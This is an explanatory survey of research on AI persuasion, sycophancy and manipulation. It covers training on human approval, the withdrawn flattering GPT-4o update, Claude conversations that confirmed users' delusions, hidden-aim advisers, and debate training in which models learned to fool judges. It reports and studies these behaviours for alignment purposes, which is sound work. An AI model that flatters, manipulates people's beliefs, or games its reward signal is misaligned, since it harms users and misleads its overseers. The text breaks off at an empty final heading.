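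Hackenburg and colleagues then used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling the newer version to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

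One of their methods closely resembles training on feedback. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies. With open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though they had not designed the reward model to favour falsehoods.

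People may not have been persuaded by the falsehoods themselves. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that made more claims of any kind tended to be more persuasive, and the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six checkable claims, about one of them inaccurate.

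Because the claims were fact-checked, we know that people heard many true claims and some false ones, which brings this design closer to separating learning from manipulation. But we don't know which claims changed their minds. Even the true claims were one-sided, because the AI was told which side to argue before it considered any evidence. A participant whose AI was told to argue the other side would have heard the opposite case. By contrast, the evidence that persuaded Ruth would have been different if the facts had been different.

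*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison, in which the control group reads information cards on the same topic. The difference between the groups shows what effect the conversation has beyond the facts on the cards. That effect could still come from clearer explanations or better answers to people's doubts, so it doesn't measure manipulation by itself.

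Political influence fades but doesn't always disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

Lasting longer doesn't make influence more legitimate, since people can remember a false claim much longer than a sound argument. But the fading matters when people collect feedback right after a conversation, because much of the change it records may be gone a month later.

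### Want: four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Lena came to depend on her assistant over a year, a change that a single conversation is too short to show. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences.

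The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to one of the versions and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people now liked the relationship-seeking versions less and the colder ones more. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

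Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on average, and the gap grew over the month. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. Yet they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder versions.

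The sadness ratings rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and sadness at an ending is only an indirect measure of wanting something. Kirk and colleagues therefore also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

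Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. That is lower than the 28% we would expect if the two changes were unrelated, since about 68% of all participants came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, relationship-seeking versions produced this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 users, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

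A developer could draw very different conclusions about the same AI depending on what they measured. After the first conversation, people rate the relationship-seeking versions much higher than the others, but after the twentieth they rate them only slightly higher. People are also sadder to part with these versions, and that difference grows over time, but they don't rate them as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues warn that AI training usually relies on preferences from single interactions, which is when this kind of AI is most appealing. Counting how often people return could also mislead developers, because some people keep wanting an AI that they enjoy less.

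The random assignment shows that the AI's manner changed what people wanted, but not whether it manipulated them. Some participants may have discovered that they valued the company. The lack of any health benefit counts against this, though people can value things that don't improve their scores on a health questionnaire. Others may have become attached partly because the AI claimed experiences it never had. Belief that AI is really conscious also rose by about 5 points among participants who used the warmer versions. Researchers could learn more by telling participants how the AI had been adjusted and asking them again what they want after some weeks without it.

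### Telling people how an AI influenced them

In several 2026 experiments, participants were told about the AI's influence during the conversation or afterwards. Telling them during the conversation can weaken the influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade people reduced its effect by about 6.7 points out of 100. Among people who received this disclosure, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with about 7% in the other groups.

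In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of the participants began to see labels that pointed out tactics such as flattery and named the aim they might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them. Confidence in those beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so greater confidence did not indicate that a person had resisted the influence.

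The difference of 12 points is more reliable than either number alone. The system offered participants topics they had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing happens in between. This could have raised both groups' scores, and the study had no group without the AI to show by how much.

The result suggests that much of the influence depended on people not recognising it, which fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence. But labelling a reply as manipulative can also make people reject sound advice. Manipulation was also hard to identify from the text. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs little more than by chance. Smith and colleagues therefore took the labels from the AI's own private plan, which users of a real product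 would not normally have.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the AI's aim. Both groups then rated its advice lower than before, but the researchers did not ask them to rate the belief again. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier study of hidden aims, asked participants after the reveal whether the aim was morally wrong. A person can condemn the AI's aim and still endorse the belief the AI left them with, so neither study shows whether participants endorsed their beliefs once they knew the aim.

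Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer by letting people reconsider a choice. They asked 2,012 people who read e-books to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers also labelled the books as sponsored and warned people in advance, the chatbot figure was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

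Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Depending on the group, 30% to 39% kept the book. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where a chatbot had promoted the sponsored books, and by 1.2 points in the search group. So roughly six in seven of the people who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive chatbot still kept it.

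Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. Their test does not establish this, because the only alternative it offered was a dollar. Someone who would have picked a different novel without the chatbot might still reasonably prefer this one to a dollar. The results also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, so they don't show how many of the people steered by the chatbot would stand by their choice. And the chatbot steered people largely by describing the other books flatly and adding warnings about them. Telling participants which books had sponsors did not give them a fair description of the books they had passed over.

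None of these three studies told participants how the AI had influenced them and then asked whether they endorsed the resulting belief or desire. Such a test would need a comparison group that had received honest advice, because telling people that an AI manipulated them is itself a strong influence, and they may reject a belief out of annoyance. If people who had received honest advice were told the same thing and gave up their new beliefs just as often, the announcement would explain the reversal better than anything the AI had done.

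## Evidence from AI systems in public use

Companies retrain models on the reactions of millions of real users, which the training experiments did not do. They rarely explain what went wrong when this retraining fails, but OpenAI did in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

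In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

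A modest change in weights can reverse what a model learns. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.4 points lower than correcting it, while the thumbs data scores agreeing 1 point higher. Agreeing then scores 0.12 points lower overall with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.16 points higher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model originally agreed half the time, ideal training at strength 10 would reduce agreement to 23% in the first case and raise it to 83% in the second. OpenAI also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

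The release tests failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the new model. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves people better, so the test couldn't reveal the error in the training signal.

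Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users' ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly. These changes give people's considered impressions more weight relative to their ratings.

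In its first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't necessarily help Alice, whose assistant learned to soothe her by pursuing much the same goal.

The episode is good evidence that a large company can misread approval at every stage from training to release. It provides little evidence about whether the update changed what anyone wanted, since most people used the updated version for only a few days and OpenAI published no measurements of its effect on them.

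### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

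The table combines the paper's definitions with rates from the summary that Anthropic published.

| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Moderate cases | Severe cases | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Emphatic agreement with what the user already suspects |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Verdicts on somebody's character |
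| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Complete messages for the user to send |

Each kind of severe case occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If no conversation fell into two categories, about one in 700 would be severe in some way. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

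In some severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built more elaborate theories on each reply. Claude rarely invented claims outright. In other severe cases, people asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict on someone who wasn't there to answer. Some asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic interest word for word and tell them when to send them.

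Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. This would not be manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but on Klenk's account it still could be, if training made Claude agree simply because agreement pleases people.

### What the thumbs ratings recorded

The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. It also agrees with the controlled experiments in which people gave sycophantic replies higher ratings. But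 nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and some may like handing decisions over to the AI.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Some users wrote that Claude had revealed a conspiracy to them, then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. In the December sample, false beliefs of this kind appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and actions that users regretted appeared in 0.018%.

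People who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, but users who had apparently acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average.

People can only give a low rating for a harm they have noticed. Someone who lost a friend over a message the assistant drafted knows that something went wrong. But if the assistant convinces a man that his neighbours are spying on him when they are not, he will be grateful, and the more convinced he is, the more grateful he will be. Training on both people's ratings would discourage the assistant from drafting such messages but encourage it to promote such false beliefs. In the experiments with simulated users, a model similarly stopped making false claims that users would discover, and instead began discouraging users in ways they might never recognise.

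The low ratings are less informative than they appear, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who say they regret what an AI led them to do will tend to rate it badly. This group would not include those who acted against their values without realising it, or who never returned to the conversation. If 100 people sent a message they hadn't really meant, 30 regretted it and 5 came back to say so, the conversations would show no sign of the other 25 regrets. The contrast therefore shows that a rating can reflect harm once the user sees it, but not how often users see it.

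### A reward model that was nearly neutral

Raw thumbs data is only one possible source of reward, so the researchers also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user request that invited a distorting answer, such as asking the model to confirm a claim or pleading to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Another Claude model then wrote 32 ordinary answers to each.

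Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. In a best-of-N test, the model picked from larger and larger sets of answers, and the share of its picks that were distorting barely changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always chose a distorting answer when there was one and another that always avoided them.

The reward model's near-zero average is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings, which suggest that training on users' approval alone would favour distortion. Something in the wider training data or instructions may have offset that preference. But a neutral reward model would not train a model out of distorting answers it already gives. The average could also hide a preference for distortion on some subjects and against it on others. Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in reward models, which favoured agreement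 on some requests and accuracy on the rest.

The test was flawed because its requests were artificial and its labels were inconsistent. The Claude model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained a model against those labels might teach it to add the phrase without changing its advice.

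### What records of conversations can't establish

The main study has no comparison group of similar people who never used Claude, so it can't show what users would have believed or done without Claude. Some users who believed in conspiracies may have held those beliefs before using it. The researchers also couldn't observe anyone's values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion.

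The researchers examined each conversation separately. Lena's year with her assistant might consist of several hundred ordinary exchanges about emails, recipes and her sister, none of which would look serious alone. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance on Claude, but a count of conversations can't show how many people have slowly come to depend on it. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards can also miss such patterns because they mostly work on single exchanges.

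The very low rates are also sensitive to small errors. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, on a scale with only four levels. If Claude wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, those errors alone would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases. The rates could also be too low, since the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

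Trends are even harder to interpret. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But the rise was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models also make fewer simple mistakes, so users may send fewer thumbs down for broken code. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if they hadn't changed.

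### Social media feeds and what people say they want

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. Their systems mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to click, share, answer or linger over them, and treat this engagement as a sign of what the user wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 806 Twitter users in the United States told researchers directly what they wanted.

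In February 2023, researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

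The table gives the differences Milli and colleagues found between the algorithm's selection and the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers about the latest tweets varied.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Political one-sidedness | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
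| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet users who judged both sets of tweets barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than those in the plain list. Someone who judged the algorithm by time spent would have called it a success with political tweets too. The differences are modest, but because the same people judged both sets, they can't be explained by the algorithm serving a different kind of user.

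The researchers next built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, largely because it left out tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Asking people what they want therefore reduced the anger in their feeds but may have made the feeds more one-sided. Whether that is a fault depends on how much it matters that people hear from opponents. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the feed could not offer many civil ones from the other side.

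The algorithm also influences the plain list used for comparison, because over the years people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. A no-AI baseline for an assistant would have the same weakness if it came from people who had already used one for a year. The study also covered only a single moment, and Milli and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

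In a newer study of 715 people on X (formerly Twitter), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the values expressed in posts and the values users said they held. Their paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, attributes the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If that is right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove it.

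### What developers say their models should serve

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that reject immediate approval as the goal. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI lists five values behind the rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

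OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how a user might respond to more information or time to think, and to raise the point where appropriate, for example when the user might regret sending an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's conclusion as the user's decision.

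This uses the idea of a considered preference as a reason to start a conversation, much as Khader recommends for adaptive preferences. The assistant would show Owen the costs of his café and then leave the choice to him. It might remind Alice of her old instruction before ordering the fast food. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. Alice's case would be hard because she might reflect, remember the instruction and still not care.

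OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision leaves these "red-line" principles unchanged.

Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, from January 2026, covers the same ground but emphasizes judgment more than fixed rules. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people, try to increase their engagement or reliance, or serve their short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help them find other sources of support. Claude may influence people through evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to their emotions only when the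 appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. Anthropic suggests that it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

This standard doesn't settle Lena's case. On reflection, she might endorse her dependence on her assistant, but only after a year of its influence. Both companies' rules also concern how a model should treat people in conversation, so a developer who follows them still has to decide which of Lena's ratings to train on.

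Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

### Rules on paper and models in use

The flattering version of GPT-4o broke OpenAI's own published rules, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' rules, found significant gaps between what developers promised and how their models behaved. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude’s new constitution*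 that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

The study of Claude conversations also cannot show whether the constitution works, because the researchers collected their main sample a month before Anthropic published the constitution. They have released the instructions they used to classify conversations, so Anthropic could repeat the measurement on later models, and other companies could apply it to their own.

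## Tests of feedback methods meant to capture what people would endorse

Developers can test a reward model by checking how well it predicts ratings it wasn't trained on. But if flattery swayed those ratings too, a reward model that favors flattery will still pass. A better test would compare the model's scores with people's considered preferences, but nobody can measure those directly. Researchers have instead tried collecting judgments under better conditions, for example after people have seen the outcome or heard opposing arguments. Each method faces the same four problems: people can be mistaken about what the AI did, be swayed in the moment, come to want something else, or have only a skewed set of answers to compare.

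### Ratings given once the outcome is known

A shopper who has just heard that a television has 8K resolution will probably rate the advice highly, but may reconsider after installing it. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS*, the first rating depends on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and an AI can raise the rating by making that prediction rosier. In their method, another AI model simulates what the user would do next and what would follow, and the rater sees this before rating. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't distort it to get a better rating if the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

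Researchers trained small open models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one experiment, training on immediate ratings raised the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of customers' choices fell to −0.71. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome led to a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true value, 0.18. When the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, the true value was still 0.12.

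Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Participants then rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
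| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly distinguish the two assistants, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

The experiment favored the method, though. The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and then told buyers whether the product met it. There was a fact to reveal, and the assistant could not change what participants wanted because the requirement was assigned. The second rating also came soon after the first, so the assistant's charm could still have affected it. Hindsight also would not stop training from promoting a brand name that happened to appear in all the good answers, because raters still compare the assistant's own answers with each other.

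### Long-term outcomes

The obvious extension is to reward an assistant for how its users are doing months later. According to Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, developers rarely use such evidence when choosing training objectives or data. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and an assistant is only one of many influences on a person's life. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that such outcomes are hard to turn into the frequent feedback that training needs.

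For now, long-term outcomes look more useful for checking a finished model than for training one, because each comparison takes many people and a long time. Suppose a warmer style of reply lowers users' well-being after six months by 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer would need roughly 6,400 people using each style (16/0.05²). A large company could manage that, but after six months it would have only one comparison between two versions of its assistant, whereas ordinary training uses thousands of comparisons between answers.

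Some studies already run shorter checks of this kind. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for advice every day for five days, and compared two forms of personalisation with a version that had none. Because every participant used an assistant, the study can measure the effects of personalisation but not the effects of having an assistant at all.

Recommender systems show how pursuing a "long-term" goal can go wrong. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing long-term value, which the platforms mostly measured by whether users stayed. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) still pairs engagement with satisfaction, describing a system that filters out overexposed kinds of content to sustain both. Lena would score highly on retention because she returns to her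 assistant every day, but measuring her well-being instead would require someone to define it. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

### Raters helped by debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that an equally capable opponent will expose a false claim. If Owen were the judge, one model would praise his café and the other would go through the costs.

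*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported an early success with debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text too, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

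Elasky and colleagues let AI judges see everything and had them mark answers to coding and logic problems as right or wrong. In three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and judges tended to summarise its claims without checking them. Further rounds of critique after the first added little benefit.

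Tests with people have given encouraging but modest results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after a debate, accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

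People's prior beliefs also affect how much these methods help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people assess controversial factual claims more than a single adviser did, especially when they already held mainstream beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges who know an AI is usually right are hard to help.

Style can also sway the judge in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchored the reader. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average, though there was too little data to confirm an effect for any single tactic. The researchers kept only rewritten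 debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure overstates the effect of using these tactics at random. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that being right gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones, and suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

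In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model through debate, using a weaker AI judge and mathematics problems with known answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured, until the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer.

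All these tests use questions that have a right answer. A critic could show Owen his costs but could not prove that Alice ought to care about her diet, so a debate on that question would consist of two models trying to change what she wants.

### Raters' working conditions

Tired or distressed raters may judge differently from rested ones, whatever the AI has written. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people who spend long periods on disturbing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fraction $f$ of judgments come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance that they choose the comforting answer by $\delta$, then the overall chance rises from $p_0$ to

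$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of judgments shift by 15 percentage points toward the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model would then score that answer 0.12 points higher. With a drift penalty of 0.1, ideal training would raise a model's chance of giving the comforting answer from 50% to 77%.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Testing the reward model on fresh ratings from the same workforce wouldn't remove it either, since those ratings would contain the same bias. Extra raters would also add less information than it seems. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

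The proposed audit looks for the bias in a model's answers. It would give three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. If the measures work, they should detect more comforting language in answers to distressed users than in answers to factual questions. The researchers have not yet collected any data, and they accept that a positive result wouldn't show that raters' distress was the cause.

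To establish that, companies would have to release records of who rated what, when, and after how much distressing work. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people comparing chatbot answers. In a simpler experiment, raters would judge the same comparisons before and after a difficult shift. This could measure one cause of momentary error, but rested raters can still be deceived or given only skewed pairs to choose from.

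### Wants inferred from inconsistent behaviour

People's behaviour is also informative when it conflicts with their own plans. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

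In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability $q$. The impulsive side takes the next item with probability $p$ whether or not the reflective side has had enough. An item is worth $v$ on average while interest lasts, and $W$ is what the time would have been worth elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

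$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With $v$ at 3 and $W$ at 1, two very different feeds can hold a user for the same time:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If a platform knows only that people view five items, it can't tell which change it has made. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, and they would say two items for one feed and five for the other. It could also count visits. If $p$ rises above 0.8 in the original feed, a person's reflective side expects to lose by visiting, so the person stays away. Longer sessions alongside fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign. Small surveys could then show where time spent is a fair guide to satisfaction.

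This mathematical model would suit the people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment who came to want an AI more while liking it less, but the paper doesn't test it on real users. It also treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones and assumes they stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in models of addiction, past use can change what a person later enjoys, but their model doesn't include this effect. Lena would say she had meant to spend every minute with her assistant, so there would be no inconsistency to detect.

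### A worked audit

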